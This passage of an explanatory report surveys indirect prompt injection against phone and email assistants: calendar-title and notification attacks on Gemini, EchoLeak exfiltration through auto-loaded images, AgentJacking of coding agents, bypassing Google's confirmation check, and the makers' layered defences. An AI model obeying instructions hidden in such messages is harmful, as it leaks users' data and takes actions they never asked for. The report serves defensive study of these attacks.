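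Filtering for known contacts can't make notifications or invitations safe. Recognising a name doesn't protect users either, because in these attacks the name they hear belongs to someone who had nothing to do with the message containing the instruction.

### Listening without looking

People holding their phones can swipe down to read their notifications, so SafeBreach expects them to use Gemini for this mostly when their hands or eyes are busy, for example while driving. They then hear Gemini's account of the messages with nothing to check it against, and may never learn of a strange message that they would notice at once on the screen.

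Most of the attacks in the calendar study also depended on the user saying something more after Gemini's first answer. An attacker can get that reply more easily in a spoken conversation, because Gemini turns on the microphone and waits after asking a question, and most people will answer. Voice use therefore increases exposure without adding a source or a tool, because it removes a chance to notice the attack and makes further replies more likely.

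### What the phone learns, the tablet knows

Yair got Gemini to save a false name for the user, "Danny", in its memory. The error was harmless, but it proved that an outsider could write to memory through a notification.

The memory is tied to the user's Google account rather than her phone. SafeBreach points out that a false entry could therefore affect Gemini on her tablet, computer or smart speaker, including devices that never receive the original message. SafeBreach describes no test on a second device, but the inference is sound if those devices use the same saved facts. The user would have to find and delete the entry, because replacing the phone wouldn't remove it.

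The scheduled task may be more serious. Yair got Gemini to set up a daily task that would read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. A notification attack normally takes effect only when the user asks for her messages, which some people seldom do. The scheduled task would make the assistant fetch new messages every evening without being asked, and any of them could contain further instructions. SafeBreach does not report testing an attack through these later messages.

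### The same access makes the assistant useful

Meta illustrates its rule with a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant has to read messages from all sorts of senders to summarise new mail, access the existing inbox to keep track of what matters, and send replies to save the user any work. These three properties make an attack possible, but an assistant without one of them does noticeably less. It misses the message from a new client if it reads only mail from close friends, and the user has to review every reply if it can't send anything without approval.

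Most of the 48 pairs are also features, so cutting one removes the feature along with the risk. Pairing notifications with the tool that creates events lets a user say "put that in my calendar" when a friend suggests dinner. Pairing email with web addresses lets her open a flight's check-in page. Reading notifications aloud lets a driver keep her eyes on the road, and it may be the main reason someone who can't see the screen has an assistant.

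Nassi and colleagues encourage users to disable every agent they don't need. But they also argue that good security should make a function safe to use instead of switching it off, and that most users can't be expected to understand the implications of the permissions they grant. That puts the main responsibility on the assistants' makers, which is fair, since Google and Apple choose which sources and tools their assistants combine by default.

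According to Jungco, Android users can reduce their exposure to notification attacks in two ways. They can turn off the Google app's permission to read, reply to and control notifications, or they can disconnect Utilities from Gemini. In the example with six sources and eight tools, turning off the permission removes one source and the tool for replying, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 pairs. Disconnecting Utilities should also remove the tool for opening web addresses, if Utilities still provides it as it did in early 2025, which leaves 5 × 6 = 30 pairs.

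Unused tools are the easiest to give up. If a user never asks about a source, the assistant will seldom read it or pick up an instruction there, although an instruction from elsewhere could still make the assistant fetch private data from it. But an injected instruction can call a tool even if the user never does. Someone who always opens her windows by hand can disconnect them from Gemini and remove six pairs without losing anything she uses.

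## Do the findings hold for other assistants and outside the laboratory?

Nearly all the detailed tests of injection against a phone assistant have targeted Gemini. Nassi and colleagues attacked it through invitation titles, FireTail through invisible characters, Miggo through an event's description and Yair through notifications. Trail of Bits got a hidden sentence into Google Assistant. Because several separate teams succeeded, the result is unlikely to depend on one team's accounts or wording. It is less clear what the findings mean for iPhone owners.

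Other assistants probably share the general weakness, since their models also receive instructions and data in one sequence. All six Android agents that Chen and colleagues tested, built on models from several companies, had it. The specific attacks may not work on every assistant, however. An event title that looks like the end of Google's event list might not work on Siri, and Apple decides which parts of an event its assistant reads and which actions need the user's approval.

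### A test of Apple's on-device model

In April 2026 RSAC, the organisation behind the security conference of that name, published an attack on the language model that Apple builds into the iPhone's operating system. Other companies' apps can also use this model, according to AppleInsider. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes two filters that Apple appears to place around the model, one for its input and one for its output. The model also has its own guardrails. The researchers combined two techniques to get past all of these and make the model produce output they had chosen, which in their published example was swearing at the user.

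The attack succeeded 76% of the time in a test with 100 random prompts. If those prompts are typical, the true success rate is probably between about 67% and 83%.

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC gives no success rate against the updated systems. RSAC had seen no sign of criminals using the attack.

The researchers entered their text through an app's access to the model, not through a calendar title or an image, and they do not report testing Siri. An outsider could exploit the same weakness only if an app passed his text to the model, as an app that summarises incoming documents would. He could then reach that app's data and functions. RSAC mentions the health data in SmartGym, a fitness app, and the family videos in VLLO, a video editor. It infers these dangers from what the apps can access and describes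 no attack on either.

RSAC also estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps that could expose the flaw. It based this on the number of App Store reviews for apps that Apple had named as using the model, and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review. An app with 1,000 reviews would therefore have between 20,000 and 200,000 customers, so this assumption alone accounts for a tenfold range. The number relevant to indirect injection is smaller, because many of these apps may never pass anything a stranger wrote to the model.

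The test suggests that neither Apple's filters nor its use of a small model on the phone would be enough to keep Siri safe. But the 76% figure is for an older model, and Siri AI runs on the generation that Apple announced in June 2026.

### The Siri that Apple shipped

Apple demonstrated Siri AI that month by having it plan a party. A presenter asked Siri for the football World Cup schedule, then told it to organise a gathering for one of the matches. According to Scientific American, Siri took the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries playing and searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies. It then drafted an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. The task involved all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

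Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 in the week of 14 September 2026, labelling it a beta and putting users on a waiting list. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data* describes it reading the user's messages, emails, photos, screen and camera view, much as Apple had promised, and creating a reminder from information on the screen. According to BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, it can also search the user's Safari browsing history and reading list.

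Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide for the digital rights group EFF, notes that Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search function. Swiping down to find an app or a contact now also brings up Siri, so people may use the assistant more often than they realise. Whether that increases their exposure to injected instructions depends on how much of their mail and messages the model reads during an ordinary search.

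Siri also often tells the user where it is looking, such as in her messages or her email, which could help her notice an attack. If she asks about the weather and Siri says it is searching her email, she has a reason to stop it. But if she asked about her email, that search would seem normal, and this is when a poisoned email is most likely to come up.

In October, iOS 27.2 let Siri remember past conversations. A poisoned conversation might therefore affect later ones, as a false entry in Gemini's memory could, though nobody seems to have tested this. The update also lets users exclude individual apps from Siri.

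The third test version of iOS 27.3, which developers received on 30 November, fixed an error that had let Siri show information from locked apps without first asking for the user's face or passcode, according to a Russian report, *Siri пробила защиту iPhone* ("Siri broke through the iPhone's protection"). The error was an ordinary programming mistake and involved no injection, but the damage from an injection depends partly on whether such checks work.

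In its June session on prompt injection, Apple advised app developers to use careful prompt design, authentication and user confirmation. Crosley notes that one of Apple's engineers cited Willison's trifecta by name. The advice doesn't show how often Siri itself follows instructions in a stranger's text.

Apple also offers outside experts up to $1 million for flaws in its Private Cloud Compute servers, but that programme covers Apple's privacy claims, not how the model handles injected instructions.

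No one appears to have published an injection test of the released Siri as of early December 2026. The tests covered in the press assessed its usefulness. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) describes one in which the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests.

Three months without a published attack is weak evidence that Siri resists injection. Researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. RSAC waited almost six months after telling Apple, and Yair published his notification attacks more than nine months after his report to Google. Someone who found a way to attack Siri in its first week could easily still be waiting to publish.

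### Copilot, ChatGPT and Samsung's phones

People also use assistants on their phones that neither Google nor Apple makes. One is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a worker's mail and documents. In 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found an attack on it that they named EchoLeak. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing injected instructions.
2. The victim later asks Copilot about something unrelated.
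3. Copilot takes in the email while preparing its answer and follows the instructions.
4. The stolen data leaves through an image that the software loads automatically.

Gemini had to open a browser to leak meeting titles in a web address, and the user might notice the browser opening. An image's address can carry data in the same way, but if the image loads automatically, the user doesn't have to click a link and sees nothing unusual.

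Scientific American calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack, although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. By the standard of Nassi and colleagues, it would be a half-click attack like theirs. Its conditions are easier to meet than the calendar attack's, because the victim's question needn't relate to the attacker's message.

Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it. EchoLeak came by email and wasn't a test of a phone, but it is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond Google, because it showed that a stranger's message could take private data out of another company's product. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described another attack on Copilot, called Reprompt, that could steal data after a single click, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).

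ChatGPT can read a calendar and an inbox if the user connects them. In September 2025 the entrepreneur Eito Miyamura posted a video of an attack on ChatGPT through a calendar invitation. In the video, the user asked ChatGPT to look at the calendar and help prepare for the day. ChatGPT read an invitation that Miyamura had planted, searched the account's email and sent private information to an address he controlled.

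Miyamura's attack took the same path as the attacks on Gemini, and the theft was more serious than that of a list of meeting titles. But the connections Miyamura used were available only in a developer mode, and the user had to approve their use. Miyamura expected people to approve such requests out of habit. That is plausible, but one staged video can't show how many people would, or how often ChatGPT would then follow the instructions in the invitation.

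Samsung's recent Galaxy phones come with Gemini and Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. The Gemini results therefore apply to a Galaxy owner who uses Gemini. They do not show how Bixby handles an invitation or a picture that contains instructions, because Bixby has its own software and tools.

### Hidden instructions in real mail

In all these cases, the researchers attacked their own accounts or test systems. Security companies have since reported hidden instructions in messages that criminals sent to real people. These messages are attempted attacks, which succeed only if an assistant reads and obeys the instructions. Even then, the user may not be harmed.

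News reports sometimes blur these differences. An August article, *Вы видите приглашение, ИИ — приказ* ("You see an invitation, the AI sees an order") (Antipov, 2026), covered a project called PromptSpy under a headline that described it as a new attack by hackers. Forcepoint, the security company that built it, calls it a "research-oriented simulation". In it, one AI agent invents a sender, a second gathers facts about the recipient, a third chooses a pretext and a fourth writes the email. The recipient sees an ordinary conference invitation, but the email also contains hidden instructions for the recipient's email assistant to trust the sender, remove any phishing warning and encourage the recipient to follow a link.

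Antipov does explain later in the article that Forcepoint was not presenting a working attack. The invitation is also only the text of an email, so PromptSpy is not evidence about calendar events.

Forcepoint ran a more controlled experiment on a program that summarises email. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes how the company gave the program both harmless emails and emails with hidden instructions. It defined success in advance, which helps stop researchers from changing the definition to suit their results. The program followed the hidden instructions every time, but it had no protections, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what a commercial assistant would do.

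The clearest account of a real campaign came from Barracuda, an email security company, on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company had analysed phishing emails designed to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The sample looked like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain and used the recipient's own address as the sender's, which helped it past filters that check where mail comes from. The email was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment. If the recipient overlooked it, the hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

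Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino names no assistant as the target and reports no case in which an assistant followed the instructions. The report also mentions an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino lists this among real-world examples but does not report that anyone sent money.

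These emails would have relied on the user to take the harmful step, as the false message from a manager did in Yair's demonstration. Asking the user to confirm a payment would help less than usual, because he would believe he was paying a genuine supplier.

Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint, another email security company, described a related trick to IEEE Spectrum. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain version of its text. In recent attacks, the mail program displayed the formatted version, while the plain version was completely different and contained an injected instruction. Rapp said an AI system could pick this up and "possibly" act on it, but he was describing what attackers had sent, not how any assistant had responded.

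### The flood of calendar invitations

Criminals now also use calendar invitations on a large scale. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Check Point, an email security company, counted a few thousand malicious invitation emails in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. The daily average in those two weeks was about 13 times September's.

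Sublime Security reported that malicious invitations rose 1,216% from July to August, and that the first half of September exceeded all of August by 1,426%. Zorz gives no counts for Sublime. If it had found 100 malicious invitations in July, these percentages would mean 1,316 in August and about 20,000 in the first half of September. Check Point's totals show that the number is no longer small, though growth this fast often starts from a very small one.

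The campaigns in Zorz's article target people, and Zorz mentions no instructions to an AI assistant in any of them. Some lead the recipient to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that collects passwords. In one example from Sublime, a Google Calendar invitation with a financial lure led to a program that would give the attacker control of the victim's computer.

They are still relevant to the attack on Gemini because they show how easily a stranger's event can reach someone's calendar, which Nassi and colleagues could not show by testing on their own accounts. Mark Morris, an engineer at Sublime, explained that email and calendars use different protocols, so a security product can quarantine the email while the meeting still appears on the calendar. An attacker who already sends thousands of invitations could add a sentence for the assistant with almost no extra effort.

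A fake event might work without such a sentence. An assistant that reads out the day's meetings could also read out a false payment warning, in a voice the user trusts. This would be ordinary phishing, delivered by the assistant.

Criminals are discussing the technique. Bitsight, a threat-monitoring company, followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. The figure combines all three subjects, so we can't tell from it how much of the growth was about injection. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injection.

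Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products, including Barracuda, Check Point, Sublime, Proofpoint and Forcepoint. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) advertises an email protection suite that adapts to prompt injection. These companies are among the few with enough customers to notice a new kind of attack, and their commercial interest doesn't make their counts false. But it gives them a reason to publish the most alarming percentage and to leave out how rare a campaign is. *Threat Spotlight* doesn't give the size of the campaign it describes, which is a good reason not to assume that the campaign was large.

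### Where assistants have obeyed

The evidence that deployed agents follow strangers' instructions is stronger for coding agents, which write and run software for programmers, than for phone assistants. @IT's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, describes an experiment called AgentJacking. Researchers sent fake error messages to Sentry, a service that collects reports of software faults. Each message contained an instruction to run a certain package, supposedly to diagnose the fault. When companies had their agents analyse the errors, the agents downloaded and ran the package.

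Agents at more than 100 companies did this, including some at large firms. The package did no damage and only contacted the researchers' server. Indirect prompt injection therefore worked against systems in real use, with data from a stranger. The article doesn't give the number of agents that received the message and ignored it, so the success rate can't be calculated.

Coding agents are also easier targets than phone assistants in one respect. Their normal work includes running commands and installing packages, and developers often let them do this without asking for approval each time. An assistant that has to ask before buying something or sending a message gives the user a chance to refuse.

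The same article describes a criminal attack with real victims. In August 2025 attackers published a malicious version of Nx, a package that programmers use. Once installed, it looked for coding agents on the victim's computer, including Gemini CLI, and instructed them to search for passwords and other secrets. The attack exposed thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations, although some agents refused to help. The case shows that criminals will use a victim's AI agent when they can. But the attackers' program was already running on the computer and instructed the agents directly, so the case is not evidence that criminals can take control of an agent by sending a message.

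Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* reports that Forcepoint found hidden instructions on live websites. Google examined Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found that the share of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to @IT. Few attacks were confirmed to have succeeded. A phone assistant that reads web pages could encounter such instructions even if no attacker had targeted its user.

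### Are there any confirmed victims?

None of these accounts identifies anyone harmed by a criminal who used an image or a calendar invitation to take control of a phone assistant. The successful Gemini attacks were demonstrations, and the reports of hidden text in real mail do not show an assistant following it.

Any victims would be hard to find. A company that filters email can count attempted attacks because it scans messages before they reach the assistant, but it usually can't see what the assistant did next. A user whose appointment has disappeared may assume that she deleted it herself, and in Miggo's attack the assistant gave the user a normal answer. Google, Apple and Microsoft can more easily connect an incoming message with the tool call that followed it, at least for the processing that runs on their own servers. The lack of known victims makes it unlikely that these attacks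 are both common and conspicuous, but there could still be a few quiet ones, such as a former partner reading someone's calendar.

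## Which protections have the makers added, and how well have they worked?

When Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini in early 2025, Google's protections against injected instructions either failed to stop the attacks or were not yet in use. Google's post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) describes the protections it had built or was still building by then. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks so that it would ignore more of them. It had also put five layers around the model: classifiers that look for injected instructions, reminders to the model, cleaning of formatted text and links, requests for user confirmation, and notices about attacks it had stopped. Most of the public record concerns Google because nearly all the published attacks on phone assistants targeted Gemini.

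### Classifiers that screen incoming data

Google's content classifiers look for malicious instructions in the emails, files and other data the assistant has fetched. If they find none, the assistant answers as usual. If one of several items contains such instructions, the software leaves that item out and answers from the rest. If all of them do, it blocks the answer. So if one calendar invitation is malicious, a user who asks about her meetings should still hear about the genuine ones. Google built the classifiers from a catalogue of attacks it compiled with outside researchers' help, and was still rolling the classifiers out in June 2025.

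Classifiers work best on text that resembles something in the catalogue. They have more trouble with a sentence the user might have written, like the one in Miggo's attack.

Google gives no error rates for the classifiers. The post says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for older filters that do a different job. Error rates matter a great deal because hostile items are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injected instructions, wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and one item in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 items, it would catch 99 of the 100 hostile ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about ten good emails or events would disappear from the assistant's answers for every attack it stopped. Google could reduce these false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier would then miss more attacks. Running a second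 model over everything the assistant fetches also adds some delay.

### Reminders to the model

Google's second layer, which it calls "security thought reinforcement", surrounds the retrieved data with instructions for the model to carry out the user's task and ignore any orders in the content. The method doesn't need a list of known attacks, so it can help against attacks with new wording.

The reminder is still only text, however. If *r* stands for the reminder, the model now computes

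P(next token | *s*, *u*, *r*, *d*, *r*)

where *s*, *u* and *d* are the maker's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved data, as before. The reminder makes obedience to *d* less likely without ruling it out. In Chen and colleagues' phone experiments, a similar warning made attacks succeed less often, but the agent more often resisted an attack without finishing the user's task. A reminder also lengthens every request by a few tokens, which is a small cost by comparison.

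### Formatted text and links

Gemini can write its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. Loading an image from an outside address can leak data, as EchoLeak showed with Microsoft's Copilot. Google prevents this by blocking images from outside addresses. Ordinary software applies this fixed rule, so the protection works even when the model follows an injected instruction.

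Google also checks links against Safe Browsing, its database of dangerous websites, and replaces a bad one in Gemini's answer with a note that it has removed a suspicious link. By the summer of 2025 the checks covered links that Gemini itself opened. SafeBreach's Or Yair found that Gemini refused addresses that the database rated unsafe or didn't recognise. It also seemed to refuse addresses on safe sites if they had extra values added to the end. Such a refusal would have stopped the theft of six meeting titles earlier in the year, because the attack sent the titles off the phone as extra values in a web address.

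A site with a good reputation can still redirect visitors elsewhere. Yair got Gemini to open an address on a trusted domain, which then redirected the phone into a Zoom call. He made his test phone fetch SafeBreach's address from his own server, and the company's real website never redirected anyone. The test didn't measure how easily a criminal could get hold of a trusted domain, though SafeBreach says that any domain with a harmless website is rated as trusted after a while.

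Link checks also don't stop data from leaving by other routes, such as the new calendar event in Miggo's attack. They can block legitimate links too. Gemini may not open a new business's website, or links from the many shops and booking services that use extra values in a web address to identify a product or reservation.

### Confirmations and notices

The fourth layer makes Gemini ask the user before taking certain actions. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all her events on Saturday, and Gemini lists the three it finds and asks her to confirm. The same question might have prevented the deletion of an appointment in the researchers' attack, since a user who had only said "thanks" would wonder why Gemini was asking to delete something.

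Google's post says that risky operations, such as deleting an event, "may" trigger a request for confirmation, so the protection depends on which operations count as risky. Creating an event looks harmless, and none of the reports on Miggo's attack mentions a request for confirmation when Gemini created the event that exposed the user's meetings. To prevent data theft, confirmations would have to cover every tool that can write where other people can read, and users would have to answer more requests with each tool added.

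The fifth layer is user notices. When another layer stops an attack, the user sees a banner with a link to an explanation. In Google's example, someone asks for a summary of a file, and the banner explains that Gemini's response has been removed. The banner alerts the user to a suspicious sender or file, but it doesn't appear for attacks that Google misses. An attacker who controls Gemini's answer could also use it to imitate a system message, such as, Yair suggests, a false error notice with a link to click.

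### The record so far

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | Nassi and colleagues report the calendar attacks to Google |
| 13 June 2025 | Google describes its five layers |
| 26 June 2025 | In a statement for the study, Google says it has deployed defences against the attacks |
| 17 August 2025 | Yair reports the notification attacks |
| 18 September 2025 | FireTail reports invisible characters in invitations, which Google declines to fix |
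| 14 November 2025 | Google confirms that better classifiers have stopped the notification attacks |
| January 2026 | Miggo publishes its calendar attack, which Google has already fixed |

After the first report, Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days to develop and deploy its defences. That period would have ended on 23 May, but Google's post appeared three weeks later, 111 days after the report. The fix for the notification attacks was confirmed 89 days after they were reported. Anyone else who had found the same flaws could have used them in the meantime. But the fixes run on Google's servers, so once ready they protected every user without an update.

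Yair's report came 65 days after Google described its layers of protection. Some of the classifiers may not have reached his phone by then, and Google later credited an improvement to the classifiers with stopping his attack.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) explains how Google keeps these layers up to date for Gemini in Workspace, the group of services that includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish works on Google's generative AI security team. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, software that invents and refines attacks, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a central catalogue. Another program then generates variations, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers and the Gemini model.

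Retraining takes time, so Google can also respond more quickly by changing the rules in a central "policy engine", which doesn't require changing any model. These rules cover confirmations, links and the order in which Gemini may call its tools. Staff can also block a particular pattern of text. An attacker can easily avoid such a block by rewording the instruction, but it can slow them down during retraining.

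Later changes in 2026 gave users and administrators more control. Google's agent for operating apps asks the user before buying anything, and since August administrators of work accounts have been able to restrict which invitations appear automatically on their users' calendars. Neither change affects how the model responds to a malicious instruction once it has read it.

### What the tests measured

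*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests the model itself. The researchers put hostile text in the data that Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 retrieved, and one of their tests used a calendar. They measured how often each attack succeeded and the false alarms, delay and extra tokens that each defence caused.

Makers can test a defence with fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed attack uses the same hostile texts against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defence responds, revises the text and tries again. Defences that held up well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, so a company that tests only with fixed attacks will overrate its protection. Training on attacks made Gemini 2.5 harder to manipulate but did not make it immune.

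The tests used the model alone, without the classifiers, link checks and confirmations that protect it in the product, so attacks on someone's phone should succeed less often than they did in the tests. Chen and colleagues' later tests of Gemini 3 Pro have the same limitation. That model still often followed injected instructions, which suggests that the newer generation still needed those other protections.

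Yair's research for SafeBreach is the nearest thing to an adaptive test of the whole product. He began with the technique that had worked in the calendar study, delayed instructions that make Gemini wait for a harmless reply before it acts. Gemini now refused every time. He doesn't say how many times he tried, and even twenty refusals in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14%. Still, the results differ clearly from those of early 2025, and Google's defences had evidently stopped the old technique.

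Yair then studied what made Gemini refuse. Gemini would act on a "yes" if it had just asked the user about that action, and he concluded that a check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last message to see whether the approval made sense. He found a way to pass the check while the user believed she was answering another question. The original technique's success rate had fallen to zero in his tests, but the adapted attack worked. Shi and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in the model.

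Gavish describes a test that covers more of the product. Google runs simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other services with a defence switched on and then off, and keeps some examples out of the training data as a check. This is a sound way to find out what a defence contributes. But many of the examples are variations on attacks already in the catalogue, so good results are weak evidence that a defence would stop a new kind of attack. Gavish says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates from before or after. The post's only percentage, a 75% increase, refers to the generation of test data.

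### Do the fixes reach the cause?

SafeBreach thinks that as long as a single model takes in both the system's instructions and outside content, an attacker only needs to seem legitimate enough to get past the protections. The history supports this. After Google strengthened its handling of calendar invitations, Yair attacked through notifications instead. Google also improved its classifiers, but a few months later Miggo described another calendar attack, with the instructions in a different field. Delayed instructions are an even better example, since they still worked in early 2025, long after Johann Rehberger had reported them to Google.

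Willison had made a similar objection before Google described its layers. An earlier post from Google's security team had said that no single defence would solve the problem, and recommended combining automated testing, monitoring, ordinary security engineering and heuristic defences, which are rules of thumb that catch many attacks but can't guarantee protection. Willison agreed that there was no single solution but doubted that heuristics would be enough to deploy such systems responsibly. Google doesn't really dispute that the problem remains unsolved. Gavish writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

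The layers have probably still helped. In early 2025 a single invitation and a "thank you" could open a window. By that summer the same trick failed, and Google had closed the simplest way of sending data out through a web address. Yair had to work out the logic of a hidden check and design an attack that got past it. A burglar or a jealous former partner is much less likely than a professional researcher to keep trying after the first refusal. Google also fixed the flaws behind the calendar, notification and Miggo attacks after the researchers reported them, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the notification attack outside the research.

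However, the difficulty has risen more for people who discover attacks than for those who copy them. Yair's finished attack was still just text in an ordinary message. Nassi and colleagues had forecast that attackers would need far more effort to beat the protections they proposed, but Google chose different ones, and Yair says he worked by trial and error. If he had sold his attack instead of reporting it, the buyer would have needed little more than a phone number to use it.

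FireTail's finding is an exception to this record because Google declined to fix it. The absence of known abuse is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since victims may never notice an attack. The most reasonable view is probably that each fix makes known attacks and close variants much harder, and that nobody outside Google can say how well it will work against new ones.

### Why people approve what they have not understood

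Asking the user to confirm actions seems like the natural defense when a model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, because the user knows what she asked for. If she requested her agenda and the assistant asks whether to open the windows, she can say no, and the attack fails.

This assumes that the user perceives the request. In Yair's demonstrations, Gemini's security check registered a request for permission followed by a "yes", but the user had heard and answered only a harmless question. SafeBreach concludes that a maker has to keep track of every channel between the assistant and the user, including output that the user doesn't notice. SafeBreach describes no trial with ordinary people, so the demonstrations don't show how many would have said yes. The proportion could well be high, because the reply Yair needed was a very natural one.

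A person can also hear a request clearly and still approve it out of habit. If an assistant asks for confirmation twice a day, and one request in a year comes from an attacker, the user gets 729 genuine requests and one false one. She learns that "yes" gets her what she wants and that reading carefully almost never changes her answer. Asking more often gives her more chances to catch an attack but also makes each request more routine. Makers do better to save confirmations for actions that would be harmful or hard to undo.

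Some confirmation requests are hard to judge even for an attentive user. The assistant may be doing what she asked with one detail changed, such as the recipient of a message or the link in a meeting. If she is asked only whether to send the message, she will approve it, because she did want to send one. Spoken confirmations make this worse, because long addresses and guest lists are tedious to listen to and easy to mishear. She may also have already accepted a false claim, for example that her manager wants the documents.

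Confirmation requests are more useful if the phone's ordinary software generates them from the action about to run, shows the recipient and contents in full, and accepts only a tap on that request as approval. The model then cannot reword the request or apply the user's "yes" to a different action. Requiring a tap makes a voice assistant less convenient, particularly in a car.

Nassi and colleagues suggest that the assistant could show a countdown with a cancel button before it acts, then report what it did and offer to reverse it. The countdown helps only if the user is looking at the screen. They recommend it as a last resort and leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk, because it makes the user responsible for preventing the attack. Reversal works for a deleted appointment or an opened window if the user finds out soon enough, but it can't undo the theft of an email that someone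 else has already read.

### What an owner can change

*The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) gives the steps for Google Calendar and Gemini's connected apps as of January 2026. Google sometimes moves its menus, so the labels may have changed.

| Change | Where to make it | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep invitations off the calendar until she replies | Google Calendar on the web: gear icon, "Settings", "Event settings", "Add invitations to my calendar", then "When I respond to invitations in email" | An overlooked invitation never appears, so she may miss a genuine meeting |
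| Disconnect an app from Gemini | The Gemini Apps page, which has a switch for each app | Questions and tasks that involve that app |
| Stop Gemini reading notifications | On Android, the Google app's permission "Notification read, reply & control" | Hearing and answering messages without touching the phone |
| Keep an app's content from Siri | iPhones with iOS 27.2 or later | Siri's help with that app |
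| Stop the assistant answering on a locked phone | The phone's or assistant's lock-screen settings | Quick questions while driving or cooking |

The calendar setting is little trouble for someone who receives few invitations and reads her email. It would irritate someone whose colleagues fill her week with meetings. "Only if the sender is known" may suit her better, although it lets in invitations from anyone she has dealt with before. Neither option keeps the event's title out of her email, and Gemini can still read it there unless she also disconnects Gmail.

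Disconnecting an app is more reliable, because Gemini then can't read any text an attacker has put there. Captain points out that this makes Gemini less useful, but that there is little point in giving it access to an app the owner never asks it about. The same goes for tools the owner never uses.

These settings don't undo an attack that has already succeeded. Yair planted a false fact in Gemini's memory and set up a task that repeated every evening, and either could outlast the message that created it. An owner who suspects an attack can look through the assistant's saved facts and scheduled tasks and delete any she doesn't recognise.

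Restricting what the assistant can do on a locked phone mainly protects against someone who picks the phone up. It does less to prevent injection, because a malicious instruction in a calendar title works just as well once the owner has unlocked the screen. But the owner is more likely to be holding the phone when she asks a question, so she can see what the assistant has written before she approves it.

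## Can an assistant be designed so that untrusted content cannot direct it?

Most of Google's protections try to make Gemini recognise or ignore injected instructions. Some researchers instead assume that a model will sometimes obey them, and limit what can happen when it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write that once an assistant has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Existing designs come fairly close to preventing untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions, but they do much less to stop a stranger from putting false information into its answers.

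Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at ETH Zurich, IBM and Google, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. So they describe six patterns for more restricted agents and apply them to ten products. One product is an email and calendar assistant that the user can type or talk to. They assume an attacker can send the user emails and invitations containing text, images and attachments.

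### One hostile title, three assistants

Suppose the user asks the assistant to list her Tuesday meetings and send the list to Anna, a colleague. An attacker has sent the user an invitation for that day with an injected instruction in the title.

An ordinary assistant fetches Tuesday's events and puts them in the context of a model that can call every tool. If the model obeys an instruction in an event's title, it may delete an appointment, open a window or email the list of events to a stranger. It may also carry out the user's request using a false list of events.

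The second assistant follows the plan-then-execute pattern, fixing its plan before it reads any data. The plan has two steps, reading Tuesday's events and emailing the result to Anna, and ordinary software blocks any tool call outside the plan. For this request, only one of the earlier example's 48 source-to-action pairs remains, from the calendar to the email. The attacker can no longer open a window, but the model still reads the event titles while it writes the email, so the attacker can make it leave out a meeting, invent one or add a link to a fake sign-in page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede this in a nearly identical example, where a user sends the day's schedule to her boss.

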